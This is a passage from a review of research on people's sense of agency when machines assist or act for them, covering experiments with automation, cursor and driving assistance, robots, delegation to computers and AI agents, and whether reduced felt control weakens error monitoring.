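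On average, participants who decided for themselves reproduced the delay as 29 ms too short. Those who waited for the alert made it 31 ms too long, and those for whom the computer acted made it 84 ms too long (F(2,178) = 6.19, p = 0.002). Comparing the first two groups is more useful, because both made the same movement and heard the same tone. The alert took away only the decision to act, but it also added an event, which might have changed how long the delay seemed. The effects were small. The 112 ms range across the groups is about 6 per cent of the average delay, and individual estimates varied by several hundred milliseconds.

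Zanatto and colleagues also tested whether being busy weakens the sense of agency, which matters because supervisors often have other work to do. Before each trial, participants memorised either two letters or eight, and afterwards said whether a particular letter had been among them. They were right 95 per cent of the time with two letters and 77 per cent with eight, so the harder version did load their memory. But the load affected the reproduced delays only in the group that waited for the alert, where the average error rose from 2 to 61 ms. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that the memory task and the key press competed for the same mental resources. That explanation does not account for the lack of effect in people who pressed the key unprompted, and an earlier experiment by Howard and collaborators had found an effect of load in that situation.

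In *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021), the same three researchers used delays of 500 to 1,500 ms and again found the strongest binding with the least automation. Automation can evidently change interval judgements at delays mostly shorter than those in the flight simulator. This time binding was also stronger under low workload, but the effect of workload is less settled than that of automation.

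The conference paper ends by advising designers to have a system alert the user about two seconds before she has to act. This advice goes beyond the experiment, because the researchers varied the delay between the key press and the tone, not the time between the alert and the key press. In the alerted group, errors did shrink as the delay before the tone grew, perhaps because a tone that came soon after the alert seemed to be the computer's doing.

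The machine can also leave the decision to the person and help carry it out. In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), Coyle, Moore and colleagues had 24 people use a mouse to hit whichever of two targets they preferred. The computer pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with a "gravity" of 0, 3, 6 or 9. At 3 and 6, the pull worked only while the person was moving the mouse. At 9, the pointer sped to the target by itself once it had left the starting area. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 ms after the hit, and participants estimated the delay.

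| Assistance | Gravity setting | Mean error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −17 ms |
| Mild | 3 | −16 ms |
| Medium | 6 | +10 ms |
| High | 9 | +5 ms |

Only the step from mild to medium assistance significantly reduced participants' sense of agency, although Coyle and colleagues had expected a gradual decline. They concluded that there may be a tipping point, below which a computer can help people without reducing their sense of agency. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild assistance, so awareness of being helped was apparently not enough to reduce it.

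The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The overall test only just reached significance (F(3,69) = 2.74, p = 0.05), and the mean time estimates differed by at most 27 ms, with standard deviations of 71 to 86 ms. Estimates also did not lengthen further when the pointer began to move on its own, which is odd because that was surely the largest shift of work from the person to the system.

### When help makes people feel more in control

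Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, built a game in which players used the left and right arrow keys to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot responded after a varying delay, which made the game harder. In the assisted version, the computer ignored every wrong key press, so the dot could not head away from the square. Players performed better and felt more in control with this assistance, even though the computer discarded a large proportion of their commands. The comparator model predicts that they would feel less in control, because their commands had a weaker connection to the dot's movements.

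In 2017, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura told participants about the assistance to test whether the effect depended on not knowing about it. The ratings still went up, as Ueda and colleagues report. At least in a game of this kind, people evidently credit themselves with the improvement even when told that a machine is helping.

Ueda and colleagues tested how far this could go. Their participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably and changed width, and the computer shrank each tracking error by a fixed percentage. If a participant's own movement would have left the cursor 100 pixels off centre, she saw it 67 pixels off at 33 per cent automation and 10 pixels off at 90 per cent. At 100 per cent, the cursor stayed on the centre whatever she did. In two further conditions, the computer enlarged the errors by 33 or 66 per cent. Participants did not know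 that the computer was altering their errors. The cursor was invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, so that they would not see it move before they moved the joystick, and it disappeared again if they stopped steering for more than a second. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had performed.

Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. The individual comparisons support a more modest claim than the researchers' summary of a rise up to about 90 per cent:

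| Automation | Felt control, compared with steering alone |
|---|---|
| −66% (errors enlarged) | lower |
| −33% (errors enlarged) | no significant difference |
| 33% | higher |
| 66% | no significant difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | no significant difference |
| 95% | lower |
| 100% | lower |

Only the mildest assistance made participants feel significantly more in control than they did when steering unaided. With more assistance, their ratings levelled off, then fell at 95 per cent. At 100 per cent, participants watched a perfectly placed cursor but felt no more in control than when the computer enlarged their errors by two thirds.

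Even when their errors counted for only a tenth of their normal size, people felt roughly as much in control as those who steered alone. In example recordings, joystick movements strayed further from the bar as assistance increased, so people steered worse while their feeling of control hardly changed. A supervisor could likewise feel in control of a vehicle that she would run off the road without assistance.

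### Cars, robot arms and swarms

Driver assistance does not always have the same effect as Ueda's cursor, even though most cars with it also leave the person steering. The engineering body SAE International sorts automated driving into six levels, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car drives itself under all conditions. At level 1, the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver does the rest. In a driving-simulator study described by Wen, Kuroki and Asama, the system intervened in the steering only when the car was leaving the road, but drivers still reported a lower sense of agency than with manual driving. The reviewers think that drivers easily noticed the interventions. Drivers also learned from each intervention that they had just made a mistake, which could by itself have lowered their ratings.

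Another group they cite found that drivers' eye and steering movements became less closely related as the level of automation increased. Wen and colleagues read this as a possible sign that people with little control of a vehicle lose the motivation to control it. However, the researchers measured the drivers' behaviour and did not ask them how they felt.

Studies of robots have found similar results. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used a joystick to make a robot arm grasp objects. The system blended their commands with its own plan, and they could turn a dial to set the amount of assistance. Their sense of agency was lower at higher levels of assistance. *SoftNash* (2025) tested virtual fixtures, which are computer-generated forces that keep a person's hand close to a set path. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, felt agency averaged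 2.1 with conventional, rigid guidance and 6.4 with none. Softer guidance raised it to 3.7 at softness 1 and 5.4 at softness 2, but only to 6.2 at softness 8, by which point accuracy had begun to suffer. Most of the feeling of control could therefore be recovered without giving up the guidance.

The most systematic comparison so far concerns swarm interfaces, which consist of many small robots that the user moves and that can also move themselves. *Effect of Robotic Modular Interface Assistance Type on Sense of Agency* (Jobert, Leone and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of assistance and found that users felt less agency as the robots became more autonomous. How the robots coordinated with one another also seemed to matter. *Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues, 2026) reported three further experiments, also on nine levels of assistance, and again found that users felt less agency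 with more assistance, regardless of task difficulty. Whether users could predict the robots' movements affected their sense of agency only with the techniques that assisted them least.

### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in so many ways that several explanations fit.

| Study | What the person does | What the machine does | Measure | Felt agency with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
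| Berberian and colleagues | Gives separate commands | Chooses, sets and engages a heading | Intervals and ratings | Falls at every step |
| Zanatto and colleagues | Presses a key once | Prompts the press or replaces it | Intervals | Falls at every step |
| Coyle and colleagues | Moves a mouse to a chosen target | Pulls the pointer towards it | Intervals | Falls between mild and medium |
| Wen and colleagues | Presses keys repeatedly | Ignores wrong presses | Ratings | Rises |
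| Ueda and colleagues | Steers continuously | Shrinks errors | Ratings | Rises at 33%, falls from 95% |
| *SoftNash* | Moves a hand continuously | Holds the hand to a path | Ratings | Falls as guidance stiffens |

**Success at the task** is the explanation with the best direct test. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) had people steer a dot around obstacles to a square that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The square's colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial counted as a success. The outcome was therefore largely luck, and the experience of steering was almost the same in successful and failed trials. Participants nevertheless said they had controlled the dot more when they succeeded. A shorter delay between command and movement also raised ratings of control, independently of success.

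This accounts well for the dot game and for the lower ratings when Ueda's computer enlarged people's errors, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In the same tracking task, participants rated their performance highest at 100 per cent automation, where felt control had collapsed. *Optimal Assistance for Object-Rearrangement Tasks in Augmented Reality* (2020) reports that computed guidance improved people's performance at tidying a virtual house but may have lowered their reported agency, a loss they seemed willing to accept. And if assistance worked mainly by preventing failure, it should increase felt control more when a task is hard. It did so in the dot game, but Jobert and colleagues found no such dependence on difficulty.

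**Who selects the action** would explain why felt agency fell in the flight simulator as soon as the machine chose the heading. In the dot game and the tracking task, the goal was fixed from the start, so the computer had no choice to take over. The three experiments in *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* give some support to the idea that selection matters. They made it harder to select an action during a continuous task, by making the stimuli harder to process, making them ambiguous or setting up conflicting responses, and each of these reduced the agency that participants reported. These results show that a harder choice lowers felt agency, but not that handing the choice to a machine does. A machine's suggestion might even make the choice easier, and Vantrepotte and collaborators found in 2022 that less choice went with more felt agency. Selection also cannot explain the mouse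 experiment, where the estimates lengthened even though people chose their own target at every level.

**The kind of input** may also matter, since the flight simulator and key-press experiments required isolated commands, while felt control rose in tasks with continuous or rapidly repeated input. Ueda and colleagues think that continuous operation helps to maintain agency even when the outcome only partly reflects what the person does. None of these experiments compared continuous with one-off input in the same task at the same level of automation, and the indirect evidence is mostly against the idea. The drivers, the users of the robot arm and the people whose hands the virtual fixtures guided were all steering continuously, yet they reported less agency with more assistance. Continuous input is clearly not enough to maintain agency, though it may still help.

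**The choice of measure** explains less of the conflict between these results than it first seems to. Every study that found a rise used ratings, while Coyle's and Zanatto's studies used only time judgements (intentional binding), whose validity as a measure of agency is disputed. But ratings fell in the flight simulator, the driving study and the robot experiments, so the results conflict even without the intentional binding data. The wording of the question may still contribute to the conflict, since Berberian's volunteers rated causation and Ueda's participants rated control.

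The remaining possibility is that people feel in control when the machine does what they were trying to do. Wen, Kuroki and Asama propose something similar for cars. In their view, a driver's predictions rarely match the exact motion of an assisted vehicle, so her sense of control depends on whether the vehicle goes where she means it to go. A machine that filters out slips helps her carry out her intention, while one that picks a heading for her replaces it. Rigid guidance of the hand interferes with the movement she is making, even if it leads to the right place.

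Wen and colleagues describe the closest thing to a test, a study of a remotely operated construction machine. When the system blended the operator's path with an ideal one, performance improved and the operator's sense of agency stayed close to its level under manual control, but it dropped sharply when the system assisted by steering toward the goal instead. *Fluidic Body* (2026) fits this pattern. Users steered a swarm of robots with one hand and felt in control, although each robot found its own position along the way. Their sense of agency fell when some robots got lost and the swarm stopped following the hand.

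Ueda and colleagues suggest a related explanation for their 90 per cent threshold: participants could roughly predict how well their joystick movements would track the bar, and could no longer credit themselves once the cursor did far better than that. An analysis of the second experiment's data supports this, as participants felt less in control when the gap between their own hidden tracking and the visible performance was larger. But the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, and had to use actual tracking as a stand-in for what participants predicted. They also expect the threshold to depend on the equipment. A tanker responds so slowly to the helm that people can hardly tell what their own steering would have achieved, so they might keep feeling in control at higher levels of automation.

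## Giving instructions to a machine that acts on its own

In most experiments on assistance, people kept steering while a computer corrected them. Someone who delegates a task gives a command and then stops acting, and the machine chooses and performs the actions that produce the outcome. A driver with lane assistance can feel through the wheel how closely the car is following her steering, but a passenger who gives a driverless taxi an address has to judge from the route whether it is taking her there.

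Theories of agency differ on what she should experience. Under the comparator model, she should feel agency for tapping in the address, perhaps for the car pulling away, and hardly at all for arriving. Under Wegner's account, she could credit herself with the whole trip, although the car is another obvious possible cause. Some definitions exclude delegation. Didion and colleagues cite one by Cornelio and collaborators that requires an individual's intentional action and a motor target, which rules out recommender systems and many autonomous systems.

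Her actual control also changes during the trip. She can choose the destination freely until she confirms it, and after that she can do only what the car's stop button and menus allow.

### From a human follower to a computer

Didion and colleagues adapted an experiment from *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014), in which 28 volunteers worked in pairs, one as leader and one as follower. The leader pressed a key whenever she liked, and 100 to 600 ms later a tone signalled the follower to press her own key as fast as she could. At the end of each trial, the screen showed which of the two had to estimate an interval. Leaders judged the gap between the tone and the follower's key press to be shorter than followers did, which Pfister and colleagues took as a sign that leaders felt some agency over what followers did.

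In a second experiment, with 23 people in the analysis, the follower's key press also produced a tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates than followers for the gap before the follower's press (a standardised difference of 0.55), but the two roles hardly differed on the gap between that press and the final tone (0.10). Pfister and colleagues suggest that this was because leaders knew the follower had caused the final tone, and because it came late, after other events. They also point out that only leaders chose when to act, and that leaders may have enjoyed a sense of power.

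In the unadjusted data from the first experiment, people strongly underestimated every interval, except when followers judged the one that ended with their own hurried reaction. Reacting to a signal may make an interval seem longer, in which case the leaders' shorter estimates need no special explanation.

Didion and colleagues put a computer in the follower's place. In their first experiment, which 36 people did online, a key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In half of the trials, participants chose the direction with an arrow key and the voice repeated it. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random. The three gaps between the key press, beep, voice and movement each lasted between 200 and 700 ms, and after each trial participants estimated the length of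 one of them.

The second experiment, with 50 people, turned the task into a game and dropped the beep. The key press led straight to the voice, which said "left" or "right", and a ghost-shaped character moved that way and won or lost ten points. Participants also rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the character to move. After exclusions, the analyses covered 35 and 47 people. The time estimates compare with those of Pfister's second experiment as follows:

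| Interval | Human follower: leaders' estimates against followers' | Computer, with a beep: estimates against the average | Computer, without a beep: estimates against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own key press to first sound | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter (the sound was the computer's voice) |
| First sound to partner's response | Shorter | No significant difference | No such interval |
| Partner's response to outcome | No significant difference | Longer | No significant difference |

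Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's response to their command but not over the final outcome. The conclusion about the response depends on the second experiment, since the first showed no binding between the beep and the voice. In both experiments, participants underestimated the gap between the key press and the sound that directly followed it, which was the beep in the first experiment and the voice in the second. The results may therefore show only that people bind a key press to whatever sound comes next, whether or not they think of the sound as a computer carrying out their command.

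The claim about the outcome has a statistical weakness. Because errors depend on an interval's true length, the researchers used a regression to predict each error from that length and analysed the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted errors), which average zero over all trials. A residual of zero therefore indicates a typical error for an interval of that length, which may still be a large underestimate. And if participants judge one interval as shorter than typical, they must judge another as longer. In the second experiment, the mean residuals were −42 ms for the response and +31 ms for the outcome. The outcome interval therefore seemed longer relative to the response interval, but this does not rule out binding to the outcome. The two intervals also differed in that only one began with the participant's own movement.

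### What people judge they have caused

Participants' time estimates did not differ significantly depending on whether they or the computer chose the direction, but their ratings differed greatly. Whether they won or lost points, participants mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen it.

Participants were asked "To which extent do you feel like you caused the character to move". Strictly speaking, they caused every movement, since the character moved only after they pressed a key, but they evidently took the question to be about where the character went. This could explain why the two measures disagreed without assuming two levels of agency. The key press triggered the voice and the movement in every condition, so a measure that responds to causation in time had little difference to detect. The conditions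 differed in who decided what would happen, and the participants' ratings reflected that.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people judged themselves to be the cause when the outcome was meaningful and their command specific. The experiments support the claim about specific commands but do not test the one about meaning, because participants gave no ratings in the first experiment, which used a meaningless square. The experiments also do not show whether people accept a bad outcome as their own. When participants could choose the direction, they chose to win points in 99 per cent of trials, and the researchers dropped the rest, so losses occurred only when the computer had chosen the direction. For delegation, the more important case is probably a specific command that turns out badly, especially when the person giving it could not have foreseen the result.

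### Orders to another person

An experiment with harmful outcomes points to a similar gap between ratings and time estimates. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys. One key gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents, while the other did nothing to her. Either way, a tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 ms. In one condition the agent decided and the commander watched, and in the other the commander decided and told the agent what to do, with both earning the five cents. Agent and commander each estimated the time from the agent's key press to the tone:

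| | Agent decides | Commander decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mean estimate | 437 ms | 487 ms |
| Commander's mean estimate | 475 ms | 477 ms |

Agents judged the interval to be 50 ms longer when they were following orders. Giving the order affected commanders' judgments no more than watching did, and a Bayes factor of 0.23 is substantial evidence against an effect of the expected size. Yet participants rated their responsibility at 82 per cent as commanders, which was not significantly different from the 89 per cent they gave themselves as agents who decided for themselves. As agents following orders, they gave themselves 41 per cent.

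Caspar and colleagues call the result socially pessimistic because neither the person who decides nor the person who acts seems to have a full sense of agency. They suspect that commanders report responsibility because they know they ought to feel it. A less troubling explanation is that commanders made no movement and were timing someone else's key press, so there was little reason to expect binding.

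Their second experiment, with 31 women in the analysis, addressed this by having commanders press a key that displayed the order on the agent's screen. Commanders now estimated the time from their own key press to the tone. Their estimates did not differ significantly across three conditions, but their responsibility ratings fell from 90 per cent when the agent had to obey to 64 per cent when the order on the screen matched the commander's choice only half the time, and to 42 per cent when the agent was free to disobey.

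The explanation for the ghost game could also apply to the commanders. The tone came in all three conditions, whatever they had ordered, so their key press caused it equally often and only their influence over the shock varied. That explanation does not fit the agents, whose estimates changed with who decided even though their key press always caused the tone, so something about acting on orders does seem to lengthen the estimated interval.

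Neither experiment shows that people feel less agency when they command an act than when they perform it themselves. In the first, commanders judged an interval that began with another person's movement. In the second, their intervals included the agent's reaction time, so they could not be compared directly with the agents' intervals. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) compared people who gave orders with people who only passed them on, and again found no difference in time estimates. The study had no condition in which people performed the act themselves, so agency could have been equally high or equally low in both roles, according to its discussion.

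### What a machine partner does to felt control

People who delegate a task to a machine may feel less in control because they are sharing the task or because their partner is a machine. A study can separate these causes by comparing a machine partner with a human partner who behaves the same way, but not by comparing people who have a machine partner with people who act alone, since those two groups differ in both respects.

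Ciardo and colleagues (2020) found that people felt less agency in a robot's presence, even though they had no need to share. Results like this are the best evidence that sharing itself matters. Pagliari and colleagues report that another person's presence has the same effect, so this loss is not specific to machines.

In *Sense of agency in joint action* (2011), the follow-up experiment that found no binding with a computer partner, Obhi and Hall also tested people with a human partner. Each participant was paired with either a computer or a person who sat beside them, hidden by a curtain, and secretly worked for the experimenters. On every trial, a tone sounded 200 ms after the participant's own key press, and a colour then indicated who had supposedly caused it. With a human partner, binding occurred whichever colour appeared, although the colour changed participants' judgements of agency.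 Obhi and Hall suggest that two people form a joint "we" identity, while working with a computer inhibits the processes behind the feeling of agency.

The lack of binding with a computer is surprising because a computer also produces the tone in ordinary binding experiments, where people readily show binding. It is also hard to reconcile with the ghost game, in which participants underestimated the time between their key press and a computer partner's voice.

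Grynszpan and colleagues (2019) had participants share control of a device with either a person or a simple program, which moved differently. Participants believed their partner was human in both cases. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) report in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* that intentional binding was still stronger with a real person. The way a partner moves may therefore affect how people experience a shared action even if they do not notice the difference.

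Woolford and Suzuki varied both the belief and the movement. They tested 46 students, each holding a motorised arm that moved a cursor to one of two virtual buttons. A tone sounded 300, 500 or 700 ms after the button press. Participants moved the cursor alone, with another student or with a computer. When they shared the cursor, it sat midway between the partners' positions and each participant felt a pull towards it. At the end, participants rated from −3 to +3 how strongly they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally.

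| Condition | Felt agency | Mean time estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.57 | 495 ms |
| With another student | 0.24 | 518 ms |
| With the computer | −2.24 | 488 ms |

The ratings changed greatly, while the average time estimates did not differ significantly. If binding is taken as a measure of agency, as it usually is, participants felt about as much agency with a computer as alone, although they said they had hardly been acting intentionally. Among those sharing with another student, however, participants who reported more agency also judged the delay to be shorter, relative to their estimates when acting alone, and tended to lead the movement. The results of the three experiments are inconsistent on whether a machine partner reduces binding.

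The ratings are easier to interpret. Sharing the cursor with a person lowered them by 2.3 points, and replacing that person with the computer lowered them by another 2.5. The second drop may have had little to do with the partner being a machine. The computer picked a button at random, never switched to the other one, and pulled the participant's hand slightly faster than people usually move. A person who behaved the same way would probably have been just as unpleasant to work with.

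Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, analysed 146 studies of trust, performance, moral behaviour and other responses, including only those in which the human and machine partners played the same role and performed equally well. They found that people's sense of their own agency was generally similar whether their partner was a human or a machine. This fits the idea that most of the second loss in the cursor task came from the computer's rigid behaviour rather than from its being a machine.

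The meta-analysis did not compare working with a partner to working alone, so its result does not contradict the finding that people feel less agency next to a robot than alone. An operator could lose a good deal of her sense of agency when she gives half of her job to a machine, but might lose none when an equally capable machine replaces her human colleague. The meta-analysis covers literature only up to February 2024 and includes studies in which people only imagined the interaction or a hidden human operated the machine.

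Zhou and colleagues' findings cast some doubt on a popular explanation for why machines reduce felt agency. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites evidence that the more agency people see in an AI system, the less they feel themselves, even if their control is unchanged. Zhou and colleagues found that people attribute less agency to machines than to other people. If this were the main influence, people should feel more agency themselves with machines, but they felt about the same with both. The effect may be real within particular experiments but too small, or too easily offset by other influences, to show up when the partner changes from human to machine.

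### Written instructions to AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes a written goal and chooses and carries out the steps towards it, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Using one is a form of delegation, but it differs from the experiments on giving commands, in which participants gave orders with at most four possible meanings and the outcome usually followed within a second or two. Didion and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to personal agents.

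Suppose a user tells an agent to "cancel the subscriptions I no longer use" and returns a few minutes later to find that it has cancelled five, including one she still wanted. The agent had to decide what counted as no longer using a subscription. Intentional binding is of little use here because the outcome comes minutes after the instruction, far beyond the delays at which researchers have reported binding. Her considered judgement about whether she caused the cancellations is easier to predict. If she had named the five subscriptions, the ghost game suggests that she would see the cancellations as her doing. Since she left the choice to the agent, she might accept that she caused the cancellations in general but not see the loss of the subscription she wanted as her doing.

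Her judgement should also depend on how faithfully she thinks the agent follows instructions. Commanders in the shock experiment felt less responsible when they knew their orders might come out wrong or the agent could ignore them. An AI agent that usually does as it is told but sometimes interprets an instruction loosely probably falls somewhere in between. This is an analogy rather than a finding about AI agents. The commanders may also have felt less responsible when the agent was free to disobey partly because they earned nothing from shocks in that condition.

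In this example, a more specific instruction would give the user a stronger sense of having caused the result, but it would give her more actual control only if the agent follows it. In the ghost game the computer always followed instructions, so participants were right to think they had chosen the character's direction. A user who names five subscriptions and never checks the result might feel just as responsible, even if the agent has also cancelled a sixth.

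In *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026) argue that AI and autonomous systems can shift responsibility, citing three 2025 papers by Salatino and collaborators on moral decisions made with such systems. They also describe a study by Petersen and Almor in which the wording of a report changed whom people held responsible for harm. People answered differently when the report said "Dr. AI advised" than when it said that someone had used the system to advise, especially if they had little experience of such systems. The study concerns responsibility for harm rather than the experience of giving an instruction, but it suggests that the way an interface describes an agent could change people's judgements about delegated actions, even if the agent does the same thing.

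Didion and colleagues recommend adding friction, which means deliberate obstacles that make people stop and think about their responsibility before or after they give an instruction. For example, an AI agent could request approval before it takes a consequential step. But they did not test any form of friction, and their participants reflected on their agency because the experiment asked them to. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether users do so unprompted, or whether thinking about their responsibility makes them more likely to notice a wrongly cancelled subscription.

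## Whether a weaker feeling of control makes people monitor worse

According to the agency hypothesis, people who feel less in control of a machine are worse at noticing its errors. Most of the support comes from experiments on attention and brain activity in which nobody supervised a machine. Researchers who study people supervising machines have usually explained monitoring lapses in other ways.

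### Missing a fault and letting it pass

Automation could make a supervisor report fewer faults by making her worse at telling faulty behaviour from correct behaviour, or by making her less willing to raise an alarm. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs both the hit rate H (the share of faults she reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of correct actions she reports as faults). Detection time, from the appearance of a fault to her report, also matters because a correct alarm can come too late to be useful.

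Signal detection theory combines H and F in a simple model. Everything the system does leaves the supervisor more or less suspicious. Faults arouse more suspicion than correct actions on average, but the two distributions overlap, and she raises an alarm whenever her suspicion passes some threshold. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

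Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. The distance between the two distributions, d′, measures how well she discriminates. The position of her threshold, c, is 0 if she is neutral and positive if she is reluctant to raise an alarm. In this invented example, a supervisor starts with the values in the first row, and automation then changes her in one of two ways:

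| Supervisor | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| More accepting | 70% | 12% | 1.70 | 0.33 |
| Worse at discriminating | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

In both cases she now misses 30 per cent of the faults instead of 20. In the second row, however, her discrimination is still about 1.7, and she has only become more accepting. An experimenter who counted missed faults but ignored false alarms could not tell the two cases apart.

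Accepting more of the system's actions is sometimes an improvement. If 20 of every 1,000 actions are faulty, the supervisor in the second row misses six faults instead of four but raises about 118 false alarms instead of 196. That would be better for someone checking a spam filter, but probably worse in a nuclear power station.

The agency hypothesis predicts that if a supervisor without a sense of agency pays less attention, her d′ should fall and her detection times should lengthen. If she also resists the system's decisions, her c should fall, because she objects more readily to both correct and faulty actions. Her hit rate could then go up or down, depending on which change affects it more.

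### Attention to what one controls

The prediction about attention draws on a search task that Wen Wen and Patrick Haggard introduced in 2018. Participants moved a mouse while four circles moved on the screen. One circle followed the mouse between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the trial. The other three followed it half the time and otherwise moved at random. Gaps then opened in the circles, and participants had to find the one circle with a single gap. They found it faster when they had had more control over it. Two further experiments suggested that a circle drew extra attention when participants lost control of it.

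The circle with the single gap was always the one linked to the mouse, so it made sense for participants to look for the circle they controlled. Other researchers later removed this incentive in stages, using arrow keys and 24 students in each experiment. When the target was on the controlled circle in only half of the trials, students with full control took 1,122 ms to find it there and 1,459 ms to find it elsewhere. In the last experiment, control no longer predicted where the target would be, an arrow told the students which key to press, and nobody told them that they controlled anything. The advantage for targets on the controlled circle shrank from 337 to 47 ms (1,252 against 1,299 ms, p = 0.02), and error rates did not differ significantly.

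Control evidently draws attention, though much of the larger effect probably came from strategy. It is less clear whether the feeling of control does so, because the experimenters varied actual control. When the target was on the controlled circle half the time, students who were better at identifying that circle did not have a significantly larger advantage (r = 0.18, p = 0.41). But with 24 people, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

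The results are also hard to apply to supervision. The controlled circle drew attention away from three others on the same screen. If a supervisor controls nothing, nothing draws her attention away in this way, so the experiments give no reason to expect her to neglect the autopilot. They do suggest that she might neglect it while controlling something else, such as a camera. The tasks also differ, because the students were looking for a gap in a shape, whereas a supervisor often has to recognise that a movement is wrong.

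Pagliari and colleagues add that people remember things better when they feel agency over them. This might help a supervisor compare the system's present state with an earlier one, but this finding too comes from people who were acting rather than monitoring.

### How the brain responds to outcomes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers average these recordings over many trials to measure how strongly the brain responds to an outcome. One such response is the feedback-related negativity, a negative wave that appears about 200 to 300 ms after people see the result of an action.

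In *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2016), participants made voluntary actions with more or less negative outcomes, sometimes when somebody else could have acted instead. They had the same control either way, and it was always obvious who had caused the outcome. Yet when somebody else could have acted, participants reported less agency and their feedback-related negativity was smaller. Beyer and colleagues interpret the smaller wave as reduced outcome monitoring.

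*Losing Control in Social Situations* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, makes it unlikely that participants were shifting the blame for bad results. The other player's presence lowered felt agency about equally whether participants lost many points or few. If they had been blaming the other player, the drop should have been larger when they lost more.

This is some of the best evidence for the agency hypothesis because felt agency and the brain response both fell while actual control stayed the same. It doesn't show that the drop in felt agency caused the smaller brain response, because another player also gives people something else to think about, which could by itself weaken their response to the outcome. A smaller brain response also doesn't mean that anyone overlooked a result.

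Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) used a similar approach to study people acting under orders in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*. The set-up resembled that of the later shock experiment with commanders, except that an experimenter stood beside the agent and gave the orders. The final sample of the first experiment was 58 women. Most agents could take five pence from the other participant instead of shocking her. Agents estimated the delay before the tone at 370 ms on average when they chose and 437 ms when they followed orders. All of them chose freely before they followed orders, so fatigue or practice might explain part of the difference.

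The second experiment used only shocks and added EEG, with 20 women in the final sample. The researchers measured the N1, a negative wave that peaks about 100 ms after a sound. A more negative value means a stronger response to the tone. The experiment also had two control conditions without shocks, in which the participant pressed a key herself or the experimenter pushed her finger down.

| Condition | Felt responsibility | N1 (microvolts) |
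|---|---|---|
| Chooses whether to give a shock | 87% | −10.70 |
| Presses a key, no shocks | 56% | −11.11 |
| Follows orders about shocks | 35% | −8.15 |
| Experimenter pushes the finger | 18% | −9.99 |

The response to the tone was about a quarter weaker when people followed orders than when they chose freely (p = 0.012), whether or not the key press delivered a shock. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people following orders process the results of their actions less, much as if somebody else had moved their hand.

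But a weaker sense of agency did not always come with a smaller N1. Participants felt least responsible when the experimenter pushed their finger, yet their brains responded more strongly to the tone in that condition than when they followed orders (p = 0.003). Something about being ordered to hurt a person seems to have weakened the response more than a loss of agency alone would. Having an experimenter stand over them may have distracted or upset them.

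Other experiments found the opposite relation between agency and the N1. Wen and colleagues' review of driving automation describes several in which the N1 was smaller when people felt agency, presumably because the brain had predicted the sound. *Rejecting unfairness enhances the implicit sense of agency in the human brain* reports that people who rejected an unfair offer judged the delay before a sound to be shorter, a sign of more agency, and had a smaller N1. Caspar and colleagues reply that their tones came too late for the usual damping of self-produced sounds. That may be right, but if a smaller N1 can accompany either more or less agency, it is a poor measure of how well people monitor. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* notes that age, education and various perceptual, motor and cognitive factors can also affect the N1.

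Findings on the feedback-related negativity are more consistent. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* cites three earlier studies in which it was smaller when people acted in another agent's presence, acted together with others or had less control over outcomes. In a Munich dissertation, Giersiepen found that people processed outcomes more strongly after a free choice because they valued choosing for its own sake, whether or not the outcome was useful to them. If so, these signals may partly reflect how much people care about a result, and a nuclear reactor supervisor has good reasons to care even if she doesn't feel in control.

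### Errors that somebody else makes

Supervisors mostly look for errors they did not make themselves. When people make a mistake, their EEG shows a negative wave called the error-related negativity. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review of research on error signals, reports that a similar wave, with a similar distribution over the scalp, appears when people watch someone else make a mistake. The brain can therefore register an error in an action it did not produce.

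Pagliari and colleagues cite five studies as evidence that error signals weaken when the sense of agency weakens. Even if that is true, a weaker signal may still be enough for a supervisor to notice a fault. To find out, researchers would have to record supervisors' error signals and their responses to the same faults, and check whether they miss more faults when the signal is weak.

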